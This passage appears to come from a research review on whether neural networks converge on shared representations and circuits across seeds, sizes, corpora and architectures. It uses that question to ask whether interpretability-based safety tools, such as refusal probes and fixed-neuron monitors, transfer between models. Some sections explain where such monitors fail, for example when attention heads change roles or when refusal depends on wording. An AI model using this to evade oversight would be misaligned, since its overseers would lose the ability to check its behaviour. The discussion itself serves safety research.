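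Nowotny and Rabinovich, in *Models Wagging the Dog*, question whether a database of simulations can establish how real nervous systems are built. Their worry is fair and also applies to neural networks, because development or training may reach only a few of the solutions counted on a grid. The 452,516 circuits are also less diverse than they may seem. In all of them, the pacemaker inhibits LP and PY, and Prinz and colleagues had selected these two neurons so that LP recovers from inhibition sooner. At that level of description, most of the circuits probably share one mechanism.

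Prinz and colleagues add that the real circuit must work under many chemical modulators, each of which changes its behaviour. Requiring the model to do the same might rule out many of the remaining combinations.

### Training does reach different solutions

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but differ in other ways that matter.

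One of their illustrations is a standard epidemic model. If each infected person infects $\beta$ others per day at the start and recovers at rate $\gamma$, early cases grow at the rate $\beta - \gamma$. The pairs $(\beta, \gamma) = (0.5, 0.3)$ and $(0.3, 0.1)$ both give growth of 0.2 per day, so early case counts can't distinguish them. But at the peak, about 9% of the population is infected in the first epidemic and about 30% in the second.

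In one experiment, fifty copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on images that had been pixelated or had their contrast changed. Classifiers for eye disease likewise differed on scans from a type of camera that was absent from the training data.

If two models respond differently to the same pixelated image, something inside them must differ, though a slightly different threshold could be enough. The result also depends on the training data. Adding pixelated images to the training set would penalise the models that fail on them, which would remove some of the room the copies had to differ. Underspecification is therefore an argument against convergence when the training data is narrow, but it doesn't settle whether models converge when the data covers nearly everything.

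### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that broad training leads neural networks to converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their objectives, data and modalities (such as text or images) differ.

The first is that general models have to do many tasks. If $S_i$ is the set of representations good enough for task $i$, a model that does $N$ tasks needs a representation in

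$$S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \dots \cap S_N,$$

and each added task can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged. Méloux and colleagues' toy networks fit the idea, since those trained on several logic gates had fewer valid explanations. But a smaller set need not be a more similar one. The equation $x^2 = 1$ has only two solutions, and they are on opposite sides of zero.

The second reason to expect convergence is capacity. Two small models may both be unable to represent the best solution and so learn different approximations of it, while two large models can both learn the solution itself. However, a larger network also has more ways to implement any given function, so greater capacity alone could equally well lead to more varied internal mechanisms.

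The third reason, simplicity bias, has to explain why models wouldn't settle on different implementations. Deep networks tend to find simple solutions among those that fit the data, and Huh and colleagues expect larger networks to do so more strongly. If that is right, the extra implementations exist but training rarely selects them. On narrow data, though, the simplest rule may be a shortcut, and models could converge on that instead of a good solution.

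Their main evidence compares language models with vision models on 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia. For each pair, they find the ten images nearest to its image in the vision model and the ten captions nearest to its caption in the language model. The score, called neighbour overlap, is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. If four of the ten match on average, the score is 0.4.

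Language models that predicted text better overlapped more with vision models, even though the two kinds of model were trained on different kinds of data.

### What the 2026 tests found

Several groups have since tested how much of this result holds. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways in which model size inflates similarity scores. Wider layers raise measures such as CKA even when the representations are unrelated, and deeper models have more pairs of layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for both, they shuffled the pairing of images and captions, repeated the analysis, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. The correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger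 and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang et al., 2026) argues that this conclusion mixes up whether a measure is local or global with whether it depends on exact distances. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that also ignores exact distances. It links all the items into one tree with the smallest possible total length and checks which links two models share. After calibration, this measure rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did. Requiring the distances to agree as well weakened the trend both locally and globally. The models seem to converge on which items are related, locally and globally, and much less on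 how far apart they are.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, are more sceptical. In a collection of only 1,024 items, a car's nearest neighbours may simply be the few other vehicles available. In a collection of millions, the nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose for a vision model and a caption about the same make for a language model. When the team enlarged the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between the two models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap remained stable when they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection's size, so the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but not on finer distinctions.

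They also found that recent language models no longer follow the original trend when reasoning and knowledge benchmarks measure capability. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, recovered a trend by using more informative captions. Across 21 language models, agreement with a vision model correlated at 0.66 with scores on a general knowledge test and at 0.73 with scores on science questions, but had no significant correlation with scores on mathematics problems. This roughly fits the argument from shared tasks, since knowledge of the world helps to describe images and arithmetic mostly doesn't. But Herbst and colleagues also used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so the objection about fine detail still applies to their result.

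Comparing text models with image models is a deliberately hard test of convergence. Auditors usually want to compare language models with each other, and the evidence for convergence there is much stronger. In Koepke and colleagues' tests, pairs of models for the same modality kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections. Six language models from different families also ordered descriptions within a category very similarly, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But language models share much of their training text, so this agreement could be due to the shared text as much as to the reality it describes.

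Even strong agreement of this kind would not make a probe trained on one set of representations work on another. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (Hoy, Lutterbach and colleagues, 2026) compared representations of the same astronomical objects from two sky surveys, using models from five families. A learned linear map between the two sets raised neighbour overlap from 0.022 to 0.042, and the gain grew with model size in every family. Overlap was still low after mapping, and the maps stretched some directions far more than others, so they were not simply rotations.

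All these tests are also correlational. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that apparent agreement may partly reflect spurious correlations, and suggests studying how models use representations in tasks. This would bring the tests closer to the interventions needed to support claims about mechanisms.

### Hard tasks and minimal networks

The argument from many tasks is a version of the contravariance principle, which the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Dan Yamins proposed in 2024. According to this principle, harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two systems that solve the same hard task are more likely to be alike. *Contravariance Theory* formalizes this as theorems for networks made of successive layers.

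The first theorem relates two kinds of match between networks. Two layers are weakly aligned if an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) converts one network's activations into the other's. They are strongly aligned if individual units match one to one, up to rescaling. Weak alignment is normally much easier to satisfy, but if it holds at two adjacent layers with a nonlinearity between them, the units that the task uses must also match individually. For example, the common ReLU nonlinearity sets negative values to zero, which puts a kink in a unit's output where its input crosses zero. If the units of the two networks were mixtures of each other, their kinks would fall in different places, and no affine map could make the next layers agree.

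Let $m$ be the smallest number of used units with which any network of this design can solve the task to the required accuracy, and let $d$ be the number of units in the first network's layer. The theorem guarantees that the matched fraction is at least

$$\frac{m}{d}.$$

If a task needs 60 units and the layer has 100, at least 60% of the layer's units match. If the layer has 6,000, only 1% are guaranteed to match. A second set of results, based on weaker assumptions, shows that if two minimal solutions to a sufficiently hard task agree up to an affine map at the final layer, they must also agree at all earlier layers.

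The assumption of minimality is implausible for language models. GPT-2 has backup name mover heads that take over when the usual heads are removed, which is clear evidence of redundancy. Minimality also conflicts with the argument that larger models converge because they have more capacity. Simplicity bias could reconcile the two if large networks behaved as though they were minimal, but the theorem doesn't establish that they do. The theorem also matches only units that pass through a nonlinearity individually, such as MLP neurons. Researchers usually look for refusal in directions in the residual stream, where no such nonlinearity fixes the directions.

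### Robust agents and causal models

*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a result that makes no assumptions about the network. In its setting, an agent observes part of its environment, makes a decision and receives some utility. The agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible decisions. An experimenter may change the environment by intervening on its variables, or by mixing several interventions at random, and tells the agent what changed.

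The theorem covers decisions that don't affect the environment, in cases where no single decision is always best. If the agent's regret stays low under all such changes, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the variables that affect its utility. The reconstruction becomes more accurate as regret falls, and is exact when regret is zero.

A simple example shows how choices can reveal a probability. Suppose it rains with probability $p = 0.2$. Carrying an umbrella is worth 1 in the rain and −1 in dry weather, and leaving it at home is worth 0. The experimenter lets the weather take its course with probability $q$ and otherwise forces rain. The umbrella's expected value is

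$$q(2p-1) + (1-q) = 1 - 2q(1-p),$$

which reaches zero at $q = 0.625$. An agent with no regret carries the umbrella below that value and leaves it at home above it. Someone who doesn't know $p$ can watch for the switch at 0.625 and work out that $p = 0.2$. An agent with small regret may switch slightly too early or too late, which makes the estimate slightly wrong.

Two agents that both meet the condition in the same environment must therefore have learned approximately the same causal facts, as far as those facts matter to their decisions, but they need not store them in the same way. The proof reconstructs the causal model from an agent's behaviour, so a lookup table of correct decisions would also satisfy it. *Contravariance Theory* cites a later result by Nayebi that is more directly about internals. It shows that two minimal systems with vanishing regret on the same tasks must have an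 invertible mapping between them. This result again requires minimality, and the mapping can be very complicated.

The condition on regret is also hard to meet. No training run covers every intervention, and a model that does well on its training distribution may rely on correlations that an intervention would break. D'Amour and colleagues' classifiers, for example, do not meet the condition.

### What prediction leaves open

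In the umbrella example, an agent that enjoys getting wet would make the opposite choice on each side of 0.625, but it would switch at the same point and reveal the same $p$. Agents with opposite goals can therefore share a causal model. This matters for safety because separately trained models could converge on the same causal model and still act on it differently.

Refusal is a disposition of this kind. Pretraining text includes dangerous questions that people refuse to answer on one website and answer in full on another. Representing how dangerous a request is and what sort of website it is on helps a model predict both replies. Next-token prediction doesn't determine which reply the model should give as an assistant, so that is left to post-training, which usually uses far less data with much narrower coverage. Two models could therefore have very similar representations of danger but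 differ in whether they refuse because of the danger or because of the wording.

The arguments for convergence therefore support some claims about a separately trained chat model much better than others.

| Claim about the new model | Support from the convergence arguments |
|---|---|
| It represents whether a request is dangerous | Fairly good if the training text was broad, because danger affects what people write next |
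| A learned map can translate the old model's representation of danger | Some, though the map may be imperfect |
| The old model's probe works without translation | Very little |
| It refuses because of the danger, not the wording | Very little from pretraining; it depends on how varied the refusal training was |

There are still reasons to expect refusal mechanisms to be similar across models. Post-training starts from a model that already represents danger, and the simplest way to produce refusals may be to connect that representation to the output. If simplicity bias favours this solution, models with similar pretraining would acquire similar refusal mechanisms even from fairly narrow refusal data. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in 13 chat models, which fits this account. This is weak evidence, however, because the models had broadly similar training, and finding a single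 direction in each model doesn't show that they all compute it in the same way.

Researchers could test the contravariance argument by training several copies of one pretrained model to refuse, some on a narrow set of English requests and others on many languages, phrasings and attempted jailbreaks. If harder tasks leave fewer solutions, the refusal mechanisms in the broadly trained copies should be more similar to one another than those in the narrowly trained copies.

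## Do the same circuits form when only the random seed or the size changes?

To find out whether training data shapes a mechanism, researchers need to know how much the mechanism varies when only the random seed or the model's size changes. Measuring this variation takes several training runs, because repeating an analysis on one model measures only the noise in the method.

### Networks that combine shuffles

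Early tests used networks small enough for researchers to try to work out the whole algorithm. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) trained networks to combine the elements of a mathematical group. One such group is the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The network receives two shuffles, $a$ and $b$, and has to output the single shuffle $ab$ that has the same effect as both together.

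Each shuffle can stand for a matrix $\rho(a)$, chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining shuffles. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks use this fact in three steps:

1. Turn the inputs into the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
2. Multiply them, which gives $\rho(ab)$.
3. Score every candidate answer $c$ by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$. The score is highest when $c = ab$, because the product is then the identity matrix.

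A group has several of these representations. The simplest one for shuffles, the sign, is +1 if a shuffle takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number, so it only narrows the answer down to 60 candidates. The "standard" representation uses 4×4 matrices and identifies the shuffle exactly.

Chughtai and colleagues found this algorithm in networks for seven groups, with two architectures and four seeds each, but the networks' representations varied. Over 50 seeds on the five-card task, networks most often learned two representations, typically the sign and the standard one. Other seeds produced different representations or more than two, and the order in which they formed also varied. They call this weak universality, meaning that the general principle recurs while the specific features and circuits vary.

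Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same task but concluded that the networks use a different algorithm, which works with sets of shuffles called cosets. One coset contains all the shuffles that move the first card to third place. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that partly reconciles the two accounts. Each standard matrix permutes five particular vectors just as its shuffle permutes the five cards, so multiplying the matrices also tracks where the cards go.

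Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by turning it into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. The program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks trained on five-card shuffles. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. The other networks may work differently, or the proof may be too loose for them, so it is unclear how many seeds share this exact algorithm. The evidence for variation in representations is stronger, because Wu and colleagues also found that each neuron belongs to a single representation.

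### The clock and the pizza

Adding hours on a clock face is a simpler task of the same kind. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and described two algorithms for it. Both start by placing each number on a circle. With 12 numbers, as on a clock, the number $t$ is at $30t$ degrees. In the sum 8 + 6, which is 14, or 2 modulo 12, the 8 is at 240° and the 6 is at 180°.

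The clock algorithm adds the angles. The total is 420°, the same direction as 60°, which is the position of 2. The network has only the coordinates of each point, so it has to add the angles through identities such as

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y.$$

This means multiplying coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other, which attention can do.

The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead:

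$$\tfrac12\big[(-0.5,\,-0.87) + (-1,\,0)\big] \approx (-0.75,\,-0.43).$$

This midpoint lies inside the circle, in the direction of 210°. Whenever two numbers add up to $c$, their midpoint lies on the line through the centre at $15c$ degrees. For $c = 2$, that line runs through 30° and 210°, so the answer is again 2. Finding the right line requires only absolute values, which a network can easily build from ReLUs.

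The two algorithms give each candidate answer $c$ a different score:

$$\text{clock: } \cos\big(30^\circ(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \text{pizza: } \big|\cos\big(15^\circ(a-b)\big)\big|\,\cos\big(30^\circ(a+b-c)\big).$$

For 8 + 6, the extra factor in the pizza score is 0.87, and 2 still gets the highest score. For 10 + 4, which also makes 2, the factor is zero because the two numbers are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a pizza network, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. The full pizza network and the clock network both got every sum right.

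Zhong and colleagues varied attention strength and network width as well as the random seed, and the first two largely determined which algorithm they found. Their results therefore don't isolate the effect of the seed, even though they looked like a clear case of different computations reaching equal accuracy.

Whether trained networks use the clock algorithm at all is now in doubt. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) looked at the inputs to the first layer of neurons after attention. Under the clock algorithm, attention would already have added the angles, so all pairs with the same sum would land on the same point on a circle. Under the pizza algorithm, the pairs would spread over a disc. They found the disc in both a "clock" and a "pizza" network that Zhong and colleagues had released, and the pattern held across hundreds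 of newly trained networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, go further and describe all these networks as versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you identify a number from 0 to 90 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. Each circle narrows the answer down to a set of numbers that are close together on that circle, and the correct answer is where the sets overlap. According to the theory, a network needs only a few circles, and the number grows with the logarithm of the modulus. Almost any selection of circles works, so two runs can use the same algorithm with different circles.

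That description is abstract enough to fit networks that differ in real ways. Networks that receive the two numbers side by side form a torus (the surface of a ring) instead of a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count this as the same kind of solution because the disc is a flattened torus. Zhong and colleagues left most of their fully accurate one-layer networks out of the main comparison because only 34% had clean circles by their strict criterion. So the clock and pizza networks are probably more alike than they first seemed, but small networks may still vary in ways that neither label covers.

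### Single neurons across seeds

Language models have too many parts for this kind of complete account, so researchers compare selected parts. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared individual neurons across five copies of GPT-2 trained from different seeds on the same data. They recorded every neuron's activation on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one copy, they found the neuron in each other copy whose activations correlated with it most strongly. They then subtracted a baseline, the best correlation after randomly rotating the other copy's layers, which shows how well a neuron would match if individual neurons had no special role. A neuron counted as universal if the average difference was above 0.5.

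Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (about 1.3%) passed, compared with 1.3% in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The neurons that recurred usually had a clear meaning. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that respond to a single letter, covering 18 of the 26 letters, and another that responds to medical text.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five seeds of GPT-2 small through training. The share of neurons that were universal grew from 4.7% after 100,000 steps to 5.7% after 300,000, and more than 80% of the universal neurons at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The figures depend heavily on the threshold. At the last checkpoint, a threshold of 0.4 gives 11.3% and one of 0.6 gives 2.4%.

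Nandan and colleagues also report that removing all the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while removing all the others changed them very little. Taken literally, this would mean that about 94% of the MLP neurons hardly affect the model's predictions, which is surprising enough to need replication.

The copies may still represent the same things despite low neuron overlap, since the same information can be spread over neurons in different combinations. They also closely match in where certain kinds of neurons appear. Gurnee and colleagues looked at neurons that raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as years, and at neurons that lower it. In all five seeds of GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise it became more common from about the middle of the network onwards, and neurons that lower it outnumbered them in the last layers. Five Pythia models from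 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters had largely the same pattern.

### The algorithm persists while its heads change

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues studied circuits in the Pythia models. These models come in many sizes, all trained on the same data, with checkpoints saved throughout training. The researchers extracted circuits for four simple tasks, including the name-completion task IOI, from models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

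The attention heads that perform a given function can change during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Late in training, the main head for continuing sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" lost that function just as a head in the last layer gained it. The model's performance stayed steady throughout. An auditor who recorded the name mover's location at 20 billion tokens would have been monitoring the wrong head after about 30 billion, even though the model was still training on the same mixture of text.

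To see whether the algorithm also changed, Tigges and colleagues first worked out the IOI circuit of the fully trained Pythia-160M. Its three steps resemble those in GPT-2 small: induction heads detect the repeated name, S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from it, and the name movers copy the other name. In the last step, copy suppression heads also lower the probability of the repeated name.

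For each step, they then compared the effect of ablating its heads with the effect of ablating everything that could have influenced the step. The heads accounted for more than 70% of the total effect in the last step and generally more than 50% in the others. These shares didn't shift dramatically at later checkpoints, even when individual heads changed roles.

The same scores were high in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The larger models also used duplicate-token heads, which the circuit in Pythia-160M lacks, and their circuits had more components. This agrees with Sun and Toneva's test, in which Pythia models scored high against each other.

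These results come from one model family and from tasks that very small models can learn. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which allow more algorithms, may give different results. They also didn't compare seeds, so a small difference between two sizes, such as the missing duplicate-token heads, could be due to the particular training run.

### When heads form, and where

Trott compared nine seeds for each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The study examined previous-token heads, which induction heads depend on. For each head, Trott measured the share of a token's attention that goes to the token just before it, averaged over all the tokens in a sentence except the first.

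Trott then followed the highest value in each model over 16 checkpoints. It rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. A single curve that depended only on the training step explained 95% of the variance ($R^2 = 0.95$) across all seeds and sizes. That is a little less impressive than it sounds, because previous-token attention starts low and ends high in every model, so any curve that rises at the right time will fit well. But the rise came at nearly the same time in each model. On average, trajectories correlated at 0.99 between seeds of the same size and at 0.95 between different sizes. Larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher peaks.

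The location of these heads varied much more. In the smallest model, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and their relative depth varied even more across model sizes. Trott measured only attention patterns, so the results don't establish that the heads have the same effect on the rest of the model.

A structure can also develop differently across seeds even when it forms at a similar time. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) maps the internal structure of a small model during training, using four seeds. The maps have the same overall layout, including a protruding group of tokens called the "spacing fin". In two seeds, the fin went through a stage in which tokens broke away from the main body, but in the other two it didn't. The cause of the difference is unknown.

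### What a change of data has to beat

Descriptions of what a part does, and of when it forms, are much more stable than descriptions of which part does it.

| Level of description | New seed, same data | New size, same data |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Similar in small arithmetic networks if described abstractly | The main IOI steps persist from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters |
| Features used to carry it out | Vary in group tasks | Some IOI circuits use an extra type of head |
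| Time at which heads form | Nearly identical for previous-token heads | Similar, slightly earlier in larger models |
| Layer in which heads form | Varies | Varies more |
| Individual neurons | About 1–6% match at the usual threshold | Not tested one to one |

Therefore, if two models trained on different corpora have name movers in different layers, or share only 3% of their neurons, that isn't evidence that the corpus mattered. It would be much more informative if one model had no name movers, or formed them ten times later. A safety tool that reads a fixed set of neurons would probably fail on a retrained copy of the same model, because few of the neurons would match.

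The stable results all concern skills that training rewards directly, such as copying a name or attending to the previous token. D'Amour and colleagues' image classifiers varied most across seeds on inputs missing from their training data, and refusal training leaves out many kinds of request. The seed could therefore matter more for refusal than for IOI.

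## Do the same circuits form when the corpus, language or architecture changes?

Retraining a model from a new seed changes which attention heads perform which roles but, for simple skills, mostly preserves the algorithm. A new corpus or architecture could change more. Researchers who look for a familiar circuit in a very different model usually find something close to it. Those who compare which heads each model depends on most find much less similarity, although the causes of the differences are harder to identify.

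### English and Chinese

In *The Same but Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared two models whose training texts share almost no tokens: GPT-2 small, trained on English, and CPM-distilled, a Chinese model with the same architecture and number of parameters. They translated the name-completion task (IOI) into Chinese and traced each model's circuit by patching the paths between attention heads.

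The circuits in GPT-2 and the Chinese model had largely the same types of head and followed the same main steps. They differed mainly in the heads that suppress a name. GPT-2's negative name movers take their input from the S-inhibition heads, while the Chinese model has a copy suppression head that takes its input directly from the duplicate-token heads. Training on Chinese text probably didn't cause this difference, because Pythia models, which were trained mostly on English, also have copy suppression heads.

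The match is coarse, since it concerns types of attention head, and there was only one model per language. The Chinese model was also worse at the task, preferring the right name in 84.5% of sentences, compared with 99.5% for GPT-2. Still, the similarity is impressive for two models with different training text, tokenizers and seeds.

Zhang and colleagues also studied models trained on both languages. In BLOOM-560M, they measured how often each head contributed strongly to the task. These frequencies correlated at 0.72 between English and Chinese IOI, but at only 0.48 between English IOI and an English task about verb tense. The tense task requires a change in the verb's form in English ("walk" to "walked") but not in Chinese. In Qwen2-0.5B, a head that copies the verb was active in both languages, but a past-tense head was frequently active only in English, where the MLP layers also helped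 to produce the right form. That head would presumably be of no use to a model trained only on Chinese, but Zhang and colleagues didn't train one to test this.

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, found an even closer similarity between the circuits for two languages inside one model. They studied how Gemma 2B, a small Google model, chooses between singular and plural verbs, such as "has" and "have". In both English and Spanish, attention head 7 in layer 13 writes whether the subject is singular or plural into the residual stream, and a few MLP neurons then read this information. One of these neurons promotes plural verbs when its activation is positive and singular verbs when it is negative.

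To test whether the languages share this signal, they took the direction along which the head's outputs vary most on English sentences and used it to steer the model on Spanish ones. Adding it made the model prefer plural verbs after singular subjects, and subtracting it did the opposite. They found similar heads in Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B. In Gemma 2 2B, steering with the English direction weakened the preference for the correct Spanish verb form but reversed it only for plural subjects.

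This is good causal evidence that one direction serves two languages. But the same Gemma model had learned both languages, so the experiment changed the analysis distribution and not the training distribution. A single model can save capacity by reusing one signal for both languages, whereas two separate models share no parameters. The result therefore doesn't show whether separately trained English and Spanish models would both represent number along a single direction.

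### Transformers and Mamba

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) provides the cleanest test of architecture, comparing Pythia-160M with Mamba-130M. Mamba models have no attention heads. They carry information forward in a state that each new token updates, and a short convolution mixes each token with the few before it. Both models were trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer, so the architecture changes while the corpus stays fixed.

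Neurons in Pythia and Mamba showed almost no sign of matching, so the team trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on every layer of both models. For each Pythia feature, they looked for the Mamba feature whose activations correlated most strongly with it over a million tokens. They also ran the two baselines this comparison needs.

| What the Pythia features are compared with | Average best correlation |
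|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model with another seed | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture thus lowered the score by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. The true gap may be slightly larger, because Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12, so Mamba offers more candidates for the best match. The matched features also sat at similar relative depths. For example, a feature in Pythia's layer 5 was most likely to have its match around Mamba's layer 10.

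The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single word, suffix or punctuation mark. Features for more complex themes typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and they also matched less well across seeds. A feature for something like deception would presumably be complex, so the averages probably overstate how well safety-relevant features match.

Wang and colleagues then looked for an induction circuit in Mamba. On a sequence A B ... A, Mamba does much the same as a transformer, but with different parts. In layer 17, the convolution combines A and B and writes the pair into the running state, and the model retrieves B when A appears again. It is unclear why Mamba stores the pair at the token after B, one position later than expected. Judged by function, this is the same circuit, but a tool that looks for attention patterns would miss it.

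### Feature spaces in related models

Features in two models can be arranged in the same way even if the models' axes point in different directions. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) tests for this by pairing SAE features that fire on the same tokens and comparing the geometry of the two sets. One of its measures, SVCCA, drops the weakest directions in each set and finds how well linear combinations of the rest correlate. Like CKA, it ignores rotations, so a high score doesn't mean a frozen probe would transfer.

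The similarity score between features in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Gemma 2 9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the features were paired at random. A second measure, which compares the distances between features, gave only 0.195, though random pairs scored close to zero. Groups of features about one subject often matched too. For 24 features about emotions in two Pythia models, SVCCA was 0.83, against 0.15 for shuffled pairs. Features about countries failed the same test in the two generations of Gemma.

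These results are narrower than the paper's title suggests. The main comparisons are between closely related models that share a tokenizer, such as two sizes of Pythia, two generations of Gemma, or Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Lan and colleagues also removed features for punctuation and kept only feature pairs that had a top-activating word in common. Typically, about 20% of the pairs remained. For the Llama models it was 7%, and the score was only 0.3. The models therefore share a core of similarly arranged features, but most of the dictionary lies outside it.

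### Which heads matter most?

These studies all look for counterparts, but a model could contain all the familiar components and still rely on each to a different degree. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) measured this reliance in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which replaces each MLP with 64 small networks and uses a router to pick eight for every token.

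Xu tested the three models on four tasks: IOI, naming a year later than a given one, continuing sequences such as the days of the week, and recalling which of two people lives in which city. For each task, Xu selected groups of heads by their attention patterns, replaced their outputs with an average, and recorded the change in how often the model's top answer was right. To check whether the effects were specific to the selected heads, Xu repeated many of the ablations with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

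The table gives the changes for IOI in percentage points. For the last two groups, the brackets show the average and standard deviation Xu reports for the random sets.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name movers | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
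| S-inhibition | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |

Removing previous-token heads does the most damage in Pythia, while removing S-inhibition heads does the most in OLMo and removing name movers does the most in OLMoE. Smaller effects can be ignored when removing random sets of heads has a similar effect. For example, OLMo loses 17 points without its name movers, but that is within one standard deviation of the effect of removing random heads.

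The other tasks also gave mixed results. On the year task, removing five selected heads lowered Pythia's score by 69 points, while removing random heads did not lower it. Removing the corresponding heads in OLMo lowered its score by less than one point. On the sequence task, removing five selected heads from OLMo's first layer lowered its score by 81 points, but removing five random heads from that layer lowered it by 58 on average, so the effect is barely specific to the selected heads. In OLMoE, previous-token heads mattered most on all three tasks other than IOI. Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models generally build on these heads, but this is hard to judge from one such model.

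Xu concludes that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model share the same main group of heads at a similar effect size. One pair in Xu's results seems to contradict this. When the models had to recall who lives where, previous-token heads were the most important group in both OLMo and OLMoE. Removing them lowered accuracy by 32 points from 79% in OLMo and by 38 points from 91% in OLMoE, a loss of about two fifths in each model. The broader finding that the most important group often differs still holds.

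### Different mechanisms, or different dependence?

Even where the main group differs, the models may share more of the mechanism than the IOI table suggests. OLMoE's top answer was right only 58.6% of the time because it was often a word that wasn't a name. But OLMoE ranked the right name above the other one on 99.6% of prompts, like the other models. Top-answer accuracy therefore depends on both whether the model produces a name and whether it picks the right one. The 26-point rise in accuracy after removing OLMoE's previous-token heads may have come mainly from the model producing a name more often.

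Xu also measured the margin, the gap between the model's scores for the two names before it converts them to probabilities. Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition heads cut its margin from 3.95 to 0.95 but hardly changed its top answers. S-inhibition heads therefore seem to contribute in all three models. In Pythia, removing the name movers alone did no harm, but removing them together with the S-inhibition heads cut accuracy to 37.6% and left the model scoring the wrong name slightly higher. All three models appear to use the classic late-layer heads to some extent.

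Backup heads complicate the comparison further. In GPT-2 small, they almost fully make up for the loss of the name movers, so by Xu's criteria the name movers might not count as a main cause even in the model where researchers discovered them. Removing a group of heads could have a small effect because the model doesn't use them or because other heads take over.

Xu reports that GPT-2 small can't do IOI, since it ranks the right name first on only 13% of prompts and above the wrong name on 57%, but still uses GPT-2's known IOI circuit as a point of comparison. Zhang and colleagues got 97.5% and 99.5% on the same two measures, in line with the original study. The discrepancy may arise because Xu chose words that are single tokens for Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, but not necessarily for GPT-2. The three larger models did well on the prompts, so the discrepancy doesn't directly undermine their results,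 but it makes an independent replication more important.

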